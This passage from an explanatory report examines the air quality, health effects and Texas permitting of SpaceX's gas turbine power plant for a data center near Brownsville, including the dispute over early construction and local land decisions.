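Neil Carman, an air quality expert, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the effect of gas plants built for data centers will depend mostly on their location. Around Brownsville, the wind usually comes off the Gulf. In its *Approval of the 2024 Annual PM2.5 NAAQS State Designations* (2024), TCEQ used a weather model to trace the 48-hour path of air arriving at South Padre Island at 2 p.m. each day from 2019 to 2022. On 74 percent of days, the air had come from the southeast. The island is about 15 miles from the data center site, but the land between them is flat, so the prevailing wind should be similar. The share over all hours may be lower, because the sea breeze is often blowing at 2 p.m.

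A southeast wind would carry the exhaust northwest, over the ship channel and toward Los Fresnos. The distances below are straight lines from the coordinates in SpaceX's registration, which The 956 Report published. The populations are rounded from the 2020 US and Mexican censuses.

| Place | Distance and direction from the site | Population | Wind that carries exhaust there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Fresnos | 10 miles northwest | 8,000 | Southeast |
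| San Benito | 20 miles northwest | 25,000 | Southeast |
| Harlingen | 26 miles northwest | 72,000 | Southeast |
| Downtown Brownsville | 9 miles west-southwest | 187,000 (whole city) | East-northeast |
| Central Matamoros, Mexico | 10 miles southwest | 510,000 (whole city) | Northeast |
| Port Isabel | 13 miles northeast | 5,000 | Southwest |

The two big cities are therefore outside the usual path of the exhaust, though they would get some of it when the wind turns, for example behind a winter cold front. Parts of Brownsville are much closer to the site than downtown is, and an east-southeast wind would carry the exhaust over the city's northern neighborhoods. Workers at the port are probably the closest people to the site. Federal air standards apply only on the US side of the border, so a Texas review could leave out Matamoros, which has more people than all the US towns in the table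 combined.

More than nine in ten Brownsville residents are Hispanic. Roughly 8 percent of Americans have asthma, and at that rate about 15,000 people in Brownsville would have it. The local figure could be quite different, partly because people without health insurance are less likely to be diagnosed.

### How NOx becomes ozone and particles

Some of the harm from NOx comes from what it turns into. Ozone forms in sunlight, in a cycle:

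1. Turbines emit mostly nitric oxide. Near the stack it reacts with ozone already in the air and becomes nitrogen dioxide, which lowers ozone for a while.
2. Sunlight splits the nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a single oxygen atom. The atom joins an oxygen molecule to make ozone.
3. By themselves, these two reactions would cancel out. But volatile organic compounds breaking down in sunlight form other chemicals that turn nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide without using up ozone.
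4. The cycle repeats and ozone builds up, until the nitrogen dioxide becomes nitric acid.

Ozone therefore tends to peak on sunny afternoons, miles downwind of where the NOx was emitted. Trees and crops give off plenty of organic compounds, so outside big cities the amount of NOx usually limits how much ozone forms. If that is true around Brownsville, a ton of NOx there could produce more ozone than a ton in central Houston. SpaceX expects its fuel cells to emit 188 tons of organic compounds each year, which would add to the supply available to react with NOx.

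Fine particles form when the nitric acid combines with ammonia to make ammonium nitrate. SpaceX's NOx treatment would release some ammonia, and farms in the Rio Grande Valley already release a lot. Ammonium nitrate turns back into gas in warm air, so in South Texas it forms mainly on cool nights and in winter. Near the coast, some of the nitric acid reacts with sea salt instead, producing larger particles that don't travel as deep into the lungs.

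### The air in Cameron County now

Cameron County's air has too many fine particles (PM2.5) but appears to meet the standards for the other pollutants that matter most here. Regulators compare a three-year average of PM2.5, in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), with the annual limit. The limits and the preliminary PM2.5 value below come from *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) and Texas Air Quality Update*, a presentation by TCEQ staff members Mahan and De Arman (2025).

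| Pollutant | Federal limit | Cameron County |
|---|---|---|
| PM2.5, annual | 9.0 µg/m³ | 10.9 for 2021–2023; 14.4 for 2022–2024 (preliminary) |
| Ozone, eight hours | 70 parts per billion (ppb) | Not among the areas that fail |
| Nitrogen dioxide, annual | 53 ppb | Meets the limit |
| Nitrogen dioxide, one hour | 100 ppb | Meets the limit |

The preliminary PM2.5 value was the highest in Texas, above that of Houston's county. The problem seems to be constant moderate pollution more than occasional bad days. The American Lung Association (2025) ranked the Brownsville area 16th worst in the country for year-round particle pollution but only 82nd for short-term spikes, with an average of 2.3 unhealthy days a year.

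The rise in Cameron County's three-year average from 10.9 to 14.4 µg/m³ is strange, because 2024 would have to be about 10.5 µg/m³ higher than 2021, the year it replaced. Over the same period, the average went from 9.9 to 9.8 in Kleberg County, further up the same coast, and rose only from 9.6 to 10.3 in neighboring Hidalgo County. Smoke or dust from abroad would have affected those counties too, so a more likely cause is something close to the Cameron monitor, such as construction, or a problem with the instrument. The two values may also come from different monitors.

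The county's 10.9 came from a monitor in Isla Blanca Park, at the southern tip of South Padre Island. TCEQ has another monitoring station at 85 East 6th Street in Brownsville, about 9 miles west-southwest of the data center site. Pollution carried from the site by a southeast wind would miss both, so levels could rise in Los Fresnos without showing up in the readings.

### Whether the particle standard will survive

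The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the limit from 12 to 9.0 µg/m³ in February 2024. Each state then had to recommend which of its counties the EPA should declare in violation. Cameron County's value was over the limit, and only Harris County, which includes most of Houston, had a higher one. TCEQ left Cameron County off its list because it blamed smoke from fires in southern Mexico and Central America, and dust from the Sahara. Twelve Texas counties were over the new limit, according to Houston Landing's *12 Texas counties failed federal air quality standards*, but TCEQ listed only four.

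TCEQ's argument has some support, since particle levels at Isla Blanca are highest in spring and summer, when the southeast wind is most common. But wind direction alone can't show how much of the pollution came from abroad, and TCEQ did not calculate what the county's level would have been without the foreign share. The agency was still collecting samples to identify the sources when it made the recommendation. The argument also concerns who is responsible for the pollution, but people in Brownsville breathe it wherever it comes from, and local exhaust adds to it.

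In November 2025 the EPA asked a federal appeals court to throw out the 9.0 limit. It argued that its 2024 decision had relied on the same material as a 2020 decision to keep the limit at 12, according to the *RAQPAC Meeting Summary* (2026) from H-GAC, the Houston area's regional planning council. Environmental groups opposed the request. The EPA then missed its 7 February 2026 deadline for declaring which counties violate the limit, which stays in force unless the court throws it out or the EPA replaces it. Even a return to 12 might not settle the matter for Cameron County, because 14.4 would violate that limit too.

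In a county that the EPA has declared in violation of the PM2.5 standard, a new plant normally faces the stricter federal review at 100 tons of NOx a year, because NOx helps form particles. The cap of just under 249 tons on SpaceX's turbines keeps them out of that review only because Cameron County has not been declared in violation. A declaration now probably wouldn't undo the turbine permit, but it could affect equipment that the state has not yet approved.

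### What the turbines would add

A simple dilution estimate gives a sense of the scale. Suppose the wind is blowing steadily from the site toward Los Fresnos, 10 miles away:

- At a typical wind speed of 5 metres a second, the exhaust arrives in a little under an hour. By then it might have spread about 6 kilometres wide and mixed through the lowest kilometre of the air. About 30 million cubic metres of air pass through that space each second.
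- At the annual cap, the turbines would release about 7.2 grams of NOx a second. In that much air it comes to about 0.24 µg/m³, or 0.13 ppb.
- The turbines might also emit around 190 tons of particles a year, a figure scaled from another Texas gas plant. That is about 5.5 grams a second, or 0.18 µg/m³ once diluted.
- If the wind blows toward the town for a third of the year, the annual averages rise by about 0.04 ppb of nitrogen dioxide and 0.06 µg/m³ of particles.

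The particle figure is about 0.7 percent of the federal limit, and the nitrogen dioxide figure is less than 0.1 percent. If the exhaust mixed through only half a kilometre of air, both would double. Particles formed from NOx would add a little more, but most of the NOx would not convert within an hour. The fuel cells would add less than a quarter as much NOx as the turbines. Under the same assumptions, they would also add about 0.2 ppb of carbon monoxide, far below the federal limit of 9,000 ppb.

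These numbers are small enough that even large errors in the assumptions wouldn't make the turbines a leading cause of fine particles in Los Fresnos. The estimate is less reliable close to the site, where the exhaust has had little time to mix. It also can't predict ozone, which depends on sunlight, temperature and what else is in the air.

### Why peak hours matter more near the site

Nitrogen dioxide has a one-hour limit as well as an annual one, because brief exposure can set off an asthma attack. SpaceX's annual cap would still allow some hours with much higher emissions, such as four and a half times the average rate if the NOx treatment failed.

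Even on a still night, when pollution mixes through only the lowest 100 metres of air, the same method gives about 6 ppb of nitrogen dioxide in Los Fresnos, well below the one-hour limit of 100 ppb. The risk is greater within a mile or two of the turbines, especially if several start up together while the wind is pulling exhaust toward the ground.

Dispersion modelling could estimate the effect on air around Brownsville. The EPA's standard model, AERMOD, uses hourly weather records, the height, temperature and flow of each stack, and the shape of nearby buildings to calculate pollutant concentrations at thousands of points around a site, including during the worst hours. SpaceX's turbine registration does not appear to contain such modelling. The company used the state's standard permit, which avoids the case-by-case review that would normally require modelling. Estimating ozone takes a more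 complicated model that also simulates chemistry across a region.

### The other sources at the port

Several other large projects are planned or under construction along the ship channel, and some would release more pollution than the turbines. The largest is probably Rio Grande LNG, one of two gas export terminals. The table lists yearly NOx emissions where figures are available.

| Source | Status | NOx, tons a year |
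|---|---|---|
| SpaceX turbines | Permitted, installation begun | 248.86 (limit) |
| SpaceX fuel cells | Under review | 57 (expected) |
| Texas LNG | Permitted, planned | 104.9 (limit proposed in 2020) |
| Rio Grande LNG | Under construction | 900 or more (rough estimate) |
| Karpower power ship | Permitted | Part of a 754-ton total |
| America First refinery | Proposed | No figure |

The Rio Grande LNG estimate is Texas LNG's figure scaled up in proportion to the gas each terminal would handle. It is probably too low, because Rio Grande LNG uses gas turbines to drive its compressors, while Texas LNG plans to use electric motors. Based on these figures, SpaceX's turbines would account for roughly a fifth of the NOx in the first four rows.

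On 14 July, TCEQ approved 12 gas engines with a combined capacity of 248 MW on the power ship, a permanently moored vessel, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Floating gas power plant aboard moored ship in South Texas gets permit* (2026). The ship is small, but it could emit nearly 754 tons a year of the main pollutants that have federal air standards. Per megawatt, that is nearly three times the estimate for SpaceX's turbines. *A 'Toxic Tour' of Brownsville's Industrial Future* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the refinery would be the country's first new one for crude oil in 50 years. Refineries release both organic compounds and NOx, so this one could supply both ingredients of ozone.

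Federal regulators examined the combined effects of the export terminals but finished before SpaceX filed its plans. Texas issues its own permits separately, and it has let data centers start up thousands of new pollution sources without any environmental review, as Simon (2026) reported in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. Long delays make the problem worse because a permit can remain valid after the conditions under which the state approved it have changed. TCEQ has extended Texas LNG's deadline to begin construction three times since 2021, and a local group, the South Texas Environmental Justice Network, went to court to overturn the third extension (Higginbotham, *South Texas Environmental Justice Network versus Texas Commission on Environmental Quality*).

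A combined review would be most useful for one-hour nitrogen dioxide levels and ozone. The sources lie along the same channel, so wind could carry exhaust from several of them over the same place. Their combined emissions could then exceed the one-hour nitrogen dioxide limit even if each source met it alone.

### What health studies have found

There is strong evidence that fine particles (PM2.5) shorten lives. One of the largest studies, *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare Population* (Di and colleagues, 2017), followed about 61 million older Americans from 2000 to 2012 and compared death rates across zip codes with different pollution levels. Each additional 10 µg/m³ of PM2.5 was associated with a 7.3 percent higher death rate, after adjustment for income, race and other factors. Where levels were below 12 µg/m³, the same increase was associated with a 13.6 percent higher death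 rate. The study found no sign of a safe level. It couldn't account for every difference between polluted and clean places, but many other studies have found the same pattern.

The same study linked each additional 10 ppb of summer ozone to a 1.1 percent higher death rate. The best evidence on nitrogen dioxide concerns children's asthma. Khreis and colleagues (2017) combined studies of children exposed to traffic pollution and found about a 5 percent higher risk of developing asthma for each additional 4 µg/m³ of nitrogen dioxide, or about 2 ppb. Traffic also produces soot and other pollutants that may account for some of this risk, so the figure may not apply to turbine exhaust, which is a different mixture.

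These results, combined with the dilution estimate, suggest a small local effect. Los Fresnos, San Benito and Harlingen have about 105,000 people, and perhaps 600 residents over 65 die each year. If the turbines raised PM2.5 by 0.1 µg/m³ in all three towns, the steeper of the two rates would imply slightly less than one extra death a year. This estimate leaves out younger people, people farther away, and the effects of ozone. Fine particles can travel hundreds of miles, so much of a power plant's total harm can come from tiny increases spread over millions of people.

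Many such plants together could have a much larger effect. The Houston Advanced Research Center, a nonprofit, modelled Texas emissions in 2031 under different ways of powering data centers (Martinez, 2026, *Texas data centers could undo years of progress on air pollution*). Statewide NOx would rise by 35 percent if data centers connected to the grid and added wind and solar on site, and by nearly 400 percent if they used conventional gas equipment on site. Particle pollution could return to levels last seen in 2006 (Martinez, 2026, *Nearly 300 Planned Data Center Projects Threaten Texas’s Air Quality Progress*).

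The upper NOx figure is hard to reconcile with the emissions developers are requesting in their permits. The 74 planned plants identified by the Environmental Integrity Project would emit about 44,000 tons of NOx a year nationwide, and Texas already emits several hundred thousand tons from all sources. An increase of nearly 400 percent makes more sense if the baseline is much narrower, such as power plants alone, or if the model is based on equipment with weak emission controls. The figure is also a projection of emissions, so it can't show what people in any one town would breathe.

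### Noise, water and wildlife

Gonzalez reported that residents have wider concerns about industry at the port, including harm to birds and marine life and strain on Brownsville's already overburdened infrastructure. Landowners and activists have similar worries about SpaceX's launch complex, according to *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas* (Leaños, 2026). Most of these complaints are about the area's industrial growth as a whole, and it is hard to say how much the data center would add. Nitrogen from its exhaust would settle on nearby wetlands, along with nitrogen from ships, farms and the export terminals.

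Water use depends mainly on how SpaceX cools its computers, since simple-cycle turbines need little water unless they inject it to control NOx. Evaporative cooling for a data center this large could use millions of gallons a day, while a closed-loop system could use far less. The turbines would run day and night, so their noise would be continuous, and their enclosures and silencers would determine how far it carried.

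## How Texas permitted the turbines, and the complaint about early construction

Texas approved SpaceX's turbines on 16 November under a standard permit, whose conditions the state wrote in advance, and the public had no chance to comment. SpaceX qualified because it kept its NOx cap 1.14 tons below the level at which federal law requires a fuller review. Satellite images suggest that the company started installing turbines before it had the permit. The company reportedly argues that federal law lets such turbines run for up to a year without a permit. That is probably wrong, because the EPA has long treated gas turbines as stationary equipment even when they sit on trailers. No public evidence shows that any of the turbines ran before the approval.

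### Two routes to an air permit

The Clean Air Act, the main federal air pollution law, requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large source of pollution, and not just before it turns the source on. A plant that could emit more than a set amount is a major source. In places that the EPA has not declared in violation of an air standard, which still include Cameron County, a new major source goes through a review called Prevention of Significant Deterioration. TCEQ runs it in Texas, roughly like this:

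1. The company lists the available controls for each pollutant and has to choose the most effective one, unless it can show that the cost or side effects would be unreasonable.
2. It models its exhaust to show that the plant would not cause or worsen a violation of an air standard.
3. It studies the likely effects on soil, plants and visibility.
4. TCEQ publishes a draft permit and takes public comment for at least 30 days. People whom the plant would affect can ask for a contested case hearing, which resembles a trial.
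5. TCEQ answers the comments and decides.

A smaller plant can register for a standard permit instead. The company shows that its equipment meets the permit's conditions, and TCEQ checks the paperwork. The public could comment when TCEQ adopted the standard permit for power plants in 2007, but individual registrations involve no public notice or right to a hearing, as Hester explains in the University of Houston essay on Texas air permits. SpaceX paid $900 to register its 748 MW of turbines, according to The 956 Report.

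### Why the threshold is 250 tons

The Clean Air Act sets two thresholds for this review. Plants in 28 listed industrial categories, such as oil refineries and large steam power plants, count as major sources if they could emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. For everything else, the threshold is 250 tons a year.

SpaceX's simple-cycle turbines get the higher threshold because they make no steam. A combined-cycle plant makes steam, so the EPA classes it as a steam power plant if it burns more than 250 million Btu of fuel an hour. SpaceX's turbines would burn about 7,500 million Btu an hour at full output, so a combined-cycle plant of similar size would be subject to the 100-ton threshold.

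The law therefore favors the less efficient design. A combined-cycle plant that made as much electricity as the eight permanent turbines would have to keep NOx in its exhaust to about 1.2 ppm to stay under 100 tons, and good SCR equipment usually achieves only 2 ppm. The plant would almost certainly need the full review, even though it would release over a third less carbon dioxide. SpaceX would face the same problem if it later added boilers to its permanent turbines.

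### What SpaceX avoided by staying under it

The full review might not have cut the turbines' NOx by much. To run them at full output under its cap, SpaceX already has to reduce NOx to about 2 ppm, which is close to what regulators normally require of large gas turbines with SCR.

It could have made more difference for fine particles. Once a plant is major for one pollutant, the review covers every other pollutant it would emit in significant amounts, which for PM2.5 means 10 tons a year. SpaceX's turbines might emit around 190 tons. Because Cameron County's air is already over the federal particle limit, SpaceX could have passed only by showing that its own contribution was too small to matter, which under EPA guidance means less than 0.13 µg/m³ as an annual average. The rough estimate for Los Fresnos, 10 miles downwind, was 0.06 µg/m³, and levels closer to the turbines would be higher.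 After modelling, SpaceX might have had to build taller stacks or use cleaner equipment, or the plant might have passed as designed.

Major sources have also had to consider controls on greenhouse gases. That requirement may end because in February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that these gases endanger the public.

The loss of a hearing probably matters less, because TCEQ seldom has to grant one. Residents near the Sandow Lakes plant asked for a contested case hearing last year, and the commissioners disposed of the request in 45 seconds by the opponents' count, according to the University of Houston essay. In February they denied ranchers and the Sierra Club a hearing on Project Matador near Amarillo, although the agency's own public interest office had recommended one. Since 2015, Texas law has also treated a draft permit as evidence that the applicant meets the legal requirements,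 so opponents must prove otherwise. SpaceX's neighbors would have gained information and a chance to comment, but probably not much power to stop the plant.

### The argument over standard permits

Standard permits are useful because they set the same limits for similar plants and save TCEQ staff from repeating the same analysis for each one. They also give companies a reason to install better controls, to stay under the threshold for federal review. The standard permit's own limit would probably allow the 35 turbines to emit 458 tons of NOx a year, so SpaceX seems to have accepted a much lower cap to avoid that review.

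The usual argument for registrations is that TCEQ can approve them within weeks. But the full review can also be quick in Texas, where applicants can pay extra to fund overtime and outside reviewers. According to the University of Houston essay, TCEQ gave a 519 MW gas plant a major permit three weeks after the application. Three weeks is shorter than a 30-day comment period, so that figure may not cover the whole process.

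The main evidence against the practice comes from Floodlight's investigation this year. Simon found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024. These included standard permits and permits by rule, an even simpler type that regulators designed for small sources such as dry cleaners. The permits covered more than 2,100 backup diesel generators, which could emit nearly 2,500 tons of NOx a year. More than half of the data centers gave NOx estimates just below the level that would have required public comment and a closer review. A Vantage data center near San Antonio, where the threshold was 100 tons, received permission to emit 99.8 tons.

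Companies may legally limit their emissions to stay under a threshold, so a number just below it is not evidence of cheating, and a plant that stays at 99.8 tons does pollute less than one at 150. The more serious finding is that several developers got a minor permit, started building and then applied for a much larger expansion. By the time the public could comment, the first plant already existed. Bruce Buckheit, who once ran air enforcement at the EPA, told Simon that regulators should have reviewed all of the equipment at the Stargate data center in Abilene together. TCEQ replied that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, but did not answer specific questions about the findings.

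In July the EPA proposed letting states decide how much public notice and comment to allow for minor permits, according to *Proposed rule could limit Texans' voice on pollution permits* (Martinez, 2026). The EPA said the change would speed up permitting without altering any emission standard. The rule would make little difference to registrations like SpaceX's, which already involve no notice, but Texas could use it to reduce public comment on other minor permits.

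### Whether the cap is enforceable

Regulators classify a plant as a major or minor source by its potential to emit, the most it could release in a year if it ran nonstop. A company can lower that figure by accepting a limit, but only if regulators can enforce the limit in practice. If SpaceX's cap did not qualify, the turbines' potential to emit would be at least the 458 tons that the standard permit's limit seems to allow, and they would be a major source.

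The Environmental Integrity Project and the Sierra Club made this argument about other Texas gas plants in an April 2025 letter to the EPA and TCEQ. According to the University of Houston essay's summary of their case, TCEQ had approved annual caps just under 250 tons without limiting operating hours, requiring a running total or demanding enough monitoring to catch a violation. A cap that an inspector can check only at the end of the year does little to stop a plant from exceeding it before then. Hester thinks the argument applies directly to data center plants with the same kind of permit.

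How well it applies to SpaceX depends on monitoring terms that have not been reported. The permit would be hard to challenge if it required continuous NOx measurement in every stack and a new 12-month total each month, but much weaker if it relied on occasional stack tests, particularly with a margin of 1.14 tons.

The groups' letter also raised formaldehyde, for which the major source threshold is only 10 tons a year. SpaceX's 35 turbines would produce about 23 tons a year before treatment, based on the EPA's standard emission factor for turbines near full load. To stay under 10 tons, the company would have to run the turbines less or use a catalyst that destroys more than half of the formaldehyde.

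A court may soon rule on some of these questions. Two environmental groups have sued Vantage and VoltaGrid, which builds on-site gas plants, in federal court in Texas for using fast-track permits meant for minor polluters, according to Law360's *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas*. If the groups win, SpaceX's permit would be an obvious one to challenge next.

### Whether the turbines and fuel cells are one project

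SpaceX's claim that its turbines and fuel cells are economically independent affects whether the expansion needs a full review. Under the law, equipment added to a minor source needs one only if it would be a major source by itself. The fuel cells stay just under the 250-ton threshold as a separate project, but would exceed it if counted together with the turbines.

The EPA's test for combining projects is whether they are substantially related, technically or economically. The agency presumes that projects three or more years apart are separate. SpaceX filed its two applications 66 days apart for the same piece of land, and TCEQ had both applications when it approved the turbines.

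If the turbines and the fuel cells are for two different data centers, as TechCrunch reported, SpaceX can argue that either project could go ahead without the other. Shared batteries, gas lines or electrical connections would weaken that argument, as would any plan to use one set of equipment as backup for the other.

If TCEQ did combine them, SpaceX probably could not avoid the full review by lowering its caps. Running the turbines about a fifth less would lower NOx emissions enough, but the fuel cells alone would use all but 5 tons of the carbon monoxide allowance, and no turbine plant of this size could run year-round while emitting only 5 tons.

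### The governor's pause

When Governor Greg Abbott ordered the audit of grid connections in August, he said the priority was "to protect Texans' safety and quality of life", according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). On 21 September he also paused TCEQ's environmental permits for data center projects until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board finished their reviews, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. SpaceX had filed its registration 13 days before the pause.

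In October, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, a group that tracks energy projects, found that TCEQ's automated system was still approving construction permits for data centers. TCEQ suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and made applicants file on paper, Mesa reported.

Abbott lost the election on 3 November. Ten days later, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers might affect nearby communities. TCEQ began issuing permits again the following Monday. It said only that it had "resumed its normal permit review process" and would apply all relevant laws, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune story.

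The official explanation is accurate but incomplete. ERCOT had answers from 433 of 465 projects by 5 November and considered that enough for its analysis. But in his September letter, Abbott told TCEQ to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", and ERCOT does not plan to report its findings until 10 December. Abbott had also asked about more than community impacts, and the notice apparently did not mention the Water Development Board.

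The survey also has little to do with SpaceX's site, because ERCOT was asking about proposed grid connections and SpaceX is not seeking one. TCEQ would probably learn nothing about the air around Brownsville even from a finished report.

The election therefore explains the timing more convincingly. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had predicted during the campaign that he would lift the pause right after the vote, and her prediction was off by nine days. She has promised a longer pause and takes office on 19 January. Within a few days of the restart, TCEQ approved 2.9 GW of gas plants for data centers, according to Thomas, who expected it to approve another 6 to 10 GW before Abbott leaves. Some of that may be a backlog, since the order stopped TCEQ from issuing permits but not necessarily from working on them. Abbott's office had not responded to questions from either news outlet when they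 published.

### The permits of 16 November

TCEQ approved SpaceX's turbines on the first working day after the governor's notice. It issued eight power plant permits that day, three of them to SpaceX, according to *SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCE) Wins Texas Air Permit 24 Days Early* (Scott, 2026). The "24 days" in that headline is wrong because Scott treated 10 December, the date of ERCOT's report, as the end of the pause. Abbott's order had no fixed end.

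Other details in the story agree with stronger sources, including the date, the 35 turbines and the NOx cap. The count of eight permits is plausible given the capacity Thomas recorded, but no other outlet seems to have reported that three of them went to SpaceX.

It is unclear what SpaceX's other two permits cover. They are not for the fuel cells, because TCEQ was still reviewing that application in December. They are probably not for the eight permanent turbines either, since Thomas describes those as part of the same permit as the 35 temporary ones. They could be for the gas plants at the Grimes County chip factory, or for smaller equipment near Brownsville, such as backup generators. If that equipment were at the same site and emitted even 2 tons of NOx a year, it would push the total over 250 tons, unless TCEQ treated it as a separate project.

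### The complaint and the satellite images

Three days before the approval, environmental groups complained to TCEQ that SpaceX had begun construction without the permit it needed. Scott reported the complaint but did not name the groups. After the approval, Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen, a former TCEQ employee, also said that evidence suggested the plant "may have been under construction even without the required permit".

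The main public evidence is Cleanview's analysis of satellite images, which led Thomas to describe the power plant as already under construction. The images can show that turbines have arrived and how they are arranged, but are less useful for telling whether workers have connected the gas lines.

Whether this broke the law depends on what counts as construction. Texas requires a permit before work begins on a "facility" that may emit air pollution, and its air law defines a facility as an individual piece of equipment, such as a turbine. SpaceX could therefore clear the land and put up the data center's walls without an air permit. The federal test for major sources is similar and covers permanent work on the equipment that will pollute, such as laying foundations or underground pipes.

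Mobile turbines need little permanent work, which makes it hard to tell when construction has begun. If SpaceX had only parked them on the site, it could say it was storing equipment. That argument would be much harder to make if workers had set the turbines on foundations or connected them to gas lines and cables. Dated photographs from the ground, delivery records or an inspection could settle whether workers had done so.

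Running the turbines without a permit would be more serious, because people nearby would have breathed the exhaust. Satellite photographs can't easily show whether turbines are running, but thermal cameras can, because the exhaust is very hot. Floodlight used thermal cameras to film turbines operating at Abilene and at xAI's sites around Memphis. Nobody appears to have published similar images from the site near Brownsville.

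| | Installing turbines | Running turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence from before 16 November | Cleanview's satellite analysis | None |
| Permit needed first | Yes, once work on the turbines themselves begins | Yes |
| Status since 16 November | Permitted | Permitted |

### Whether turbines can run for a year without a permit

SpaceX answered the complaint by saying that federal law allows such turbines to operate for up to a year before they need a permit, according to Scott. The wording deserves some caution, because the same story doesn't explain where the statement came from and reports that SpaceX did not respond to requests for comment. A similar argument was used in Mississippi, where regulators decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without air permits and xAI installed its turbines in Southaven on that basis, Scientific American reported.

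The one-year period most likely comes from the rules on "nonroad engines", such as those in bulldozers and portable generators. The argument for an exemption starts well but fails at the last step:

1. The permit rules apply to stationary sources, and the Clean Air Act says that a nonroad engine is not one.
2. Under EPA rules, an engine on wheels or a trailer can count as nonroad if it stays in one place for no more than 12 months.
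3. But the Act's definition of a nonroad engine leaves out any engine that has to meet federal emission standards for new stationary sources. The EPA has had such standards for gas turbines since 1979.

A large gas turbine is therefore a stationary source even if it was recently trucked in. On 15 January 2026, the EPA restated its decades-old policy that such turbines need permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. That month it also updated its turbine standards and created a category for temporary turbines, which can stay at a site for up to two years under looser NOx limits. Turbines in this category still need permits.

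SpaceX would have trouble qualifying for the exemption even if the nonroad rule covered turbines. An engine is ineligible from the start if its owner intends to keep it in place for more than 12 months. SpaceX has given no date for removing the 35 turbines, and large replacements are scarce. Swapping one temporary unit for another that does the same job would not restart the 12-month period.

SpaceX may instead have meant the federal operating permit, which gathers all of a plant's air pollution requirements into one document. A plant needs one if it could emit 100 tons a year of a pollutant, and the owner generally has 12 months after the plant starts running to apply. SpaceX's turbines would be well over the 100-ton threshold, so the company may be right that it has a year to seek an operating permit. The complaint, however, was about the permit it needed before construction. Earthjustice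 treated the two permits as separate requirements in its notice to xAI over the Southaven turbines and alleged that xAI had neither.

SpaceX registered the temporary turbines with TCEQ in September, which is also hard to reconcile with a belief that it needed no permit. However, a cautious company might have registered them anyway if it expected them to stay for more than a year.

### Enforcement and appeals

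As of 6 December, there were no reports of a penalty, an enforcement case or a court challenge over the turbines. TCEQ does not seem to have responded publicly to the complaint. The November permit would not excuse any earlier violations, but it limits them to the period before 16 November.

TCEQ may take a long time to act. Guerra told Simon that the agency had more than 1,400 unresolved enforcement cases and had settled 39 in the past year. TCEQ disputed the criticism, saying that it carried out more than 100,000 investigations in 2025 and that the small number of enforcement actions reflected good compliance.

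Fines might not deter SpaceX. The federal maximum is a little over $120,000 a day for each violation, and courts usually impose far less. For two months of early construction, the maximum would be about $7.5 million if a court counted a single violation, or about $260 million if it counted each turbine separately. Even the larger figure is about 1 percent of the project's cost, which SpaceX might be willing to pay to start two months sooner.

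Opponents generally have 30 days to challenge a TCEQ decision in state court, which would give them until about 16 December. They could also sue SpaceX in federal court for building a major source without the right permit, if they could show that the cap is unenforceable or that the turbines and fuel cells are one project. That route has become less certain because the US Justice Department is arguing in the Southaven case that private enforcement of the Clean Air Act is unconstitutional, according to the University of Houston essay. The public should eventually get a chance to comment on the operating permit, but the turbines could have been running for a year or more by then.

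## Who decides locally, and what supporters and opponents say

Starbase is now the only local government with broad power over the site, and two of its three commissioners work for SpaceX. On 29 August, before SpaceX had disclosed what it would build, Brownsville gave up its authority over the land in return for up to $220 million for water projects. Cameron County refused on 17 November to go further with a ten-year tax break, but that decision affects only how much tax SpaceX pays. Starbase will consider its own tax break on 9 December.

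Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to halt data center approvals, will have little power over the turbines, which already have a permit. She could do more about the fuel cells if the state hasn't approved them when she takes office on 19 January.

### How Brownsville gave up the land

Brownsville's commissioners voted unanimously at the end of a six-hour special Saturday meeting to release 444.45 acres and approve a water agreement. They approved the two together because SpaceX would not accept one without the other, according to KRGV's *Brownsville commissioners approve 444 acre disannexation and SpaceX water agreement* (2026). The San Antonio Current reported that the release covered both the city limits and the surrounding area where a Texas city keeps some control over development. Brownsville can therefore no longer zone, permit or tax the land.

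Sheila McCorkle, a SpaceX vice president for legal and regulatory matters, told the commissioners that the city provided no utilities or other services there. She said Starbase could provide them faster and more cheaply, and that the land would give SpaceX access to the ship channel. She ruled out rocket launches and engine tests on the tract but did not say what the company would build. Brownsville's mayor, John Cowen Jr., told The Texas Tribune two days later that he believed SpaceX would move rockets across the land to barges bound for Louisiana.

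Water was the city's main reason for agreeing. Brownsville gets about 70 percent of its supply from the Rio Grande, and two projects would nearly double that total supply. One would recycle wastewater to add 8 million gallons a day, and the other would expand a desalination plant by about 10 million gallons a day. Together they would cost about $242 million, and SpaceX's money and an existing state grant would cover all but about $9 million.

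Cowen also argued that Brownsville would have lost the land anyway, because SpaceX could have sued. Texas courts can order a city to release land that it annexed but failed to serve, but a case would have taken at least months, and SpaceX wanted an answer that day. The commissioners asked for 72 hours, and McCorkle refused. When Commissioner Tino Villarreal asked "What's the rush?", she replied that the company liked to do things as quickly as possible, according to FOX 26 Houston's *SpaceX pledges up to $220M for Brownsville water projects after land de-annexation* (2026).

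The mayor defended the price by saying the vacant land brought the city only $200 to $250 a year in property tax, according to KRGV's *'I did not feel comfortable'* (2026). That was a fair description of the land in August, but it did not account for what SpaceX planned to build there. The company has since estimated the project's taxable value at $13.8 billion in the first year. At about 0.6 percent, roughly Brownsville's tax rate, the city would receive more than $80 million that year, and less as the computers aged. Brownsville might have waived the tax or refused to allow the data center, so it did not necessarily lose that money. But the commissioners could not weigh the potential revenue against SpaceX's offer because they did not know about the data center.

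### Whether SpaceX avoided a moratorium

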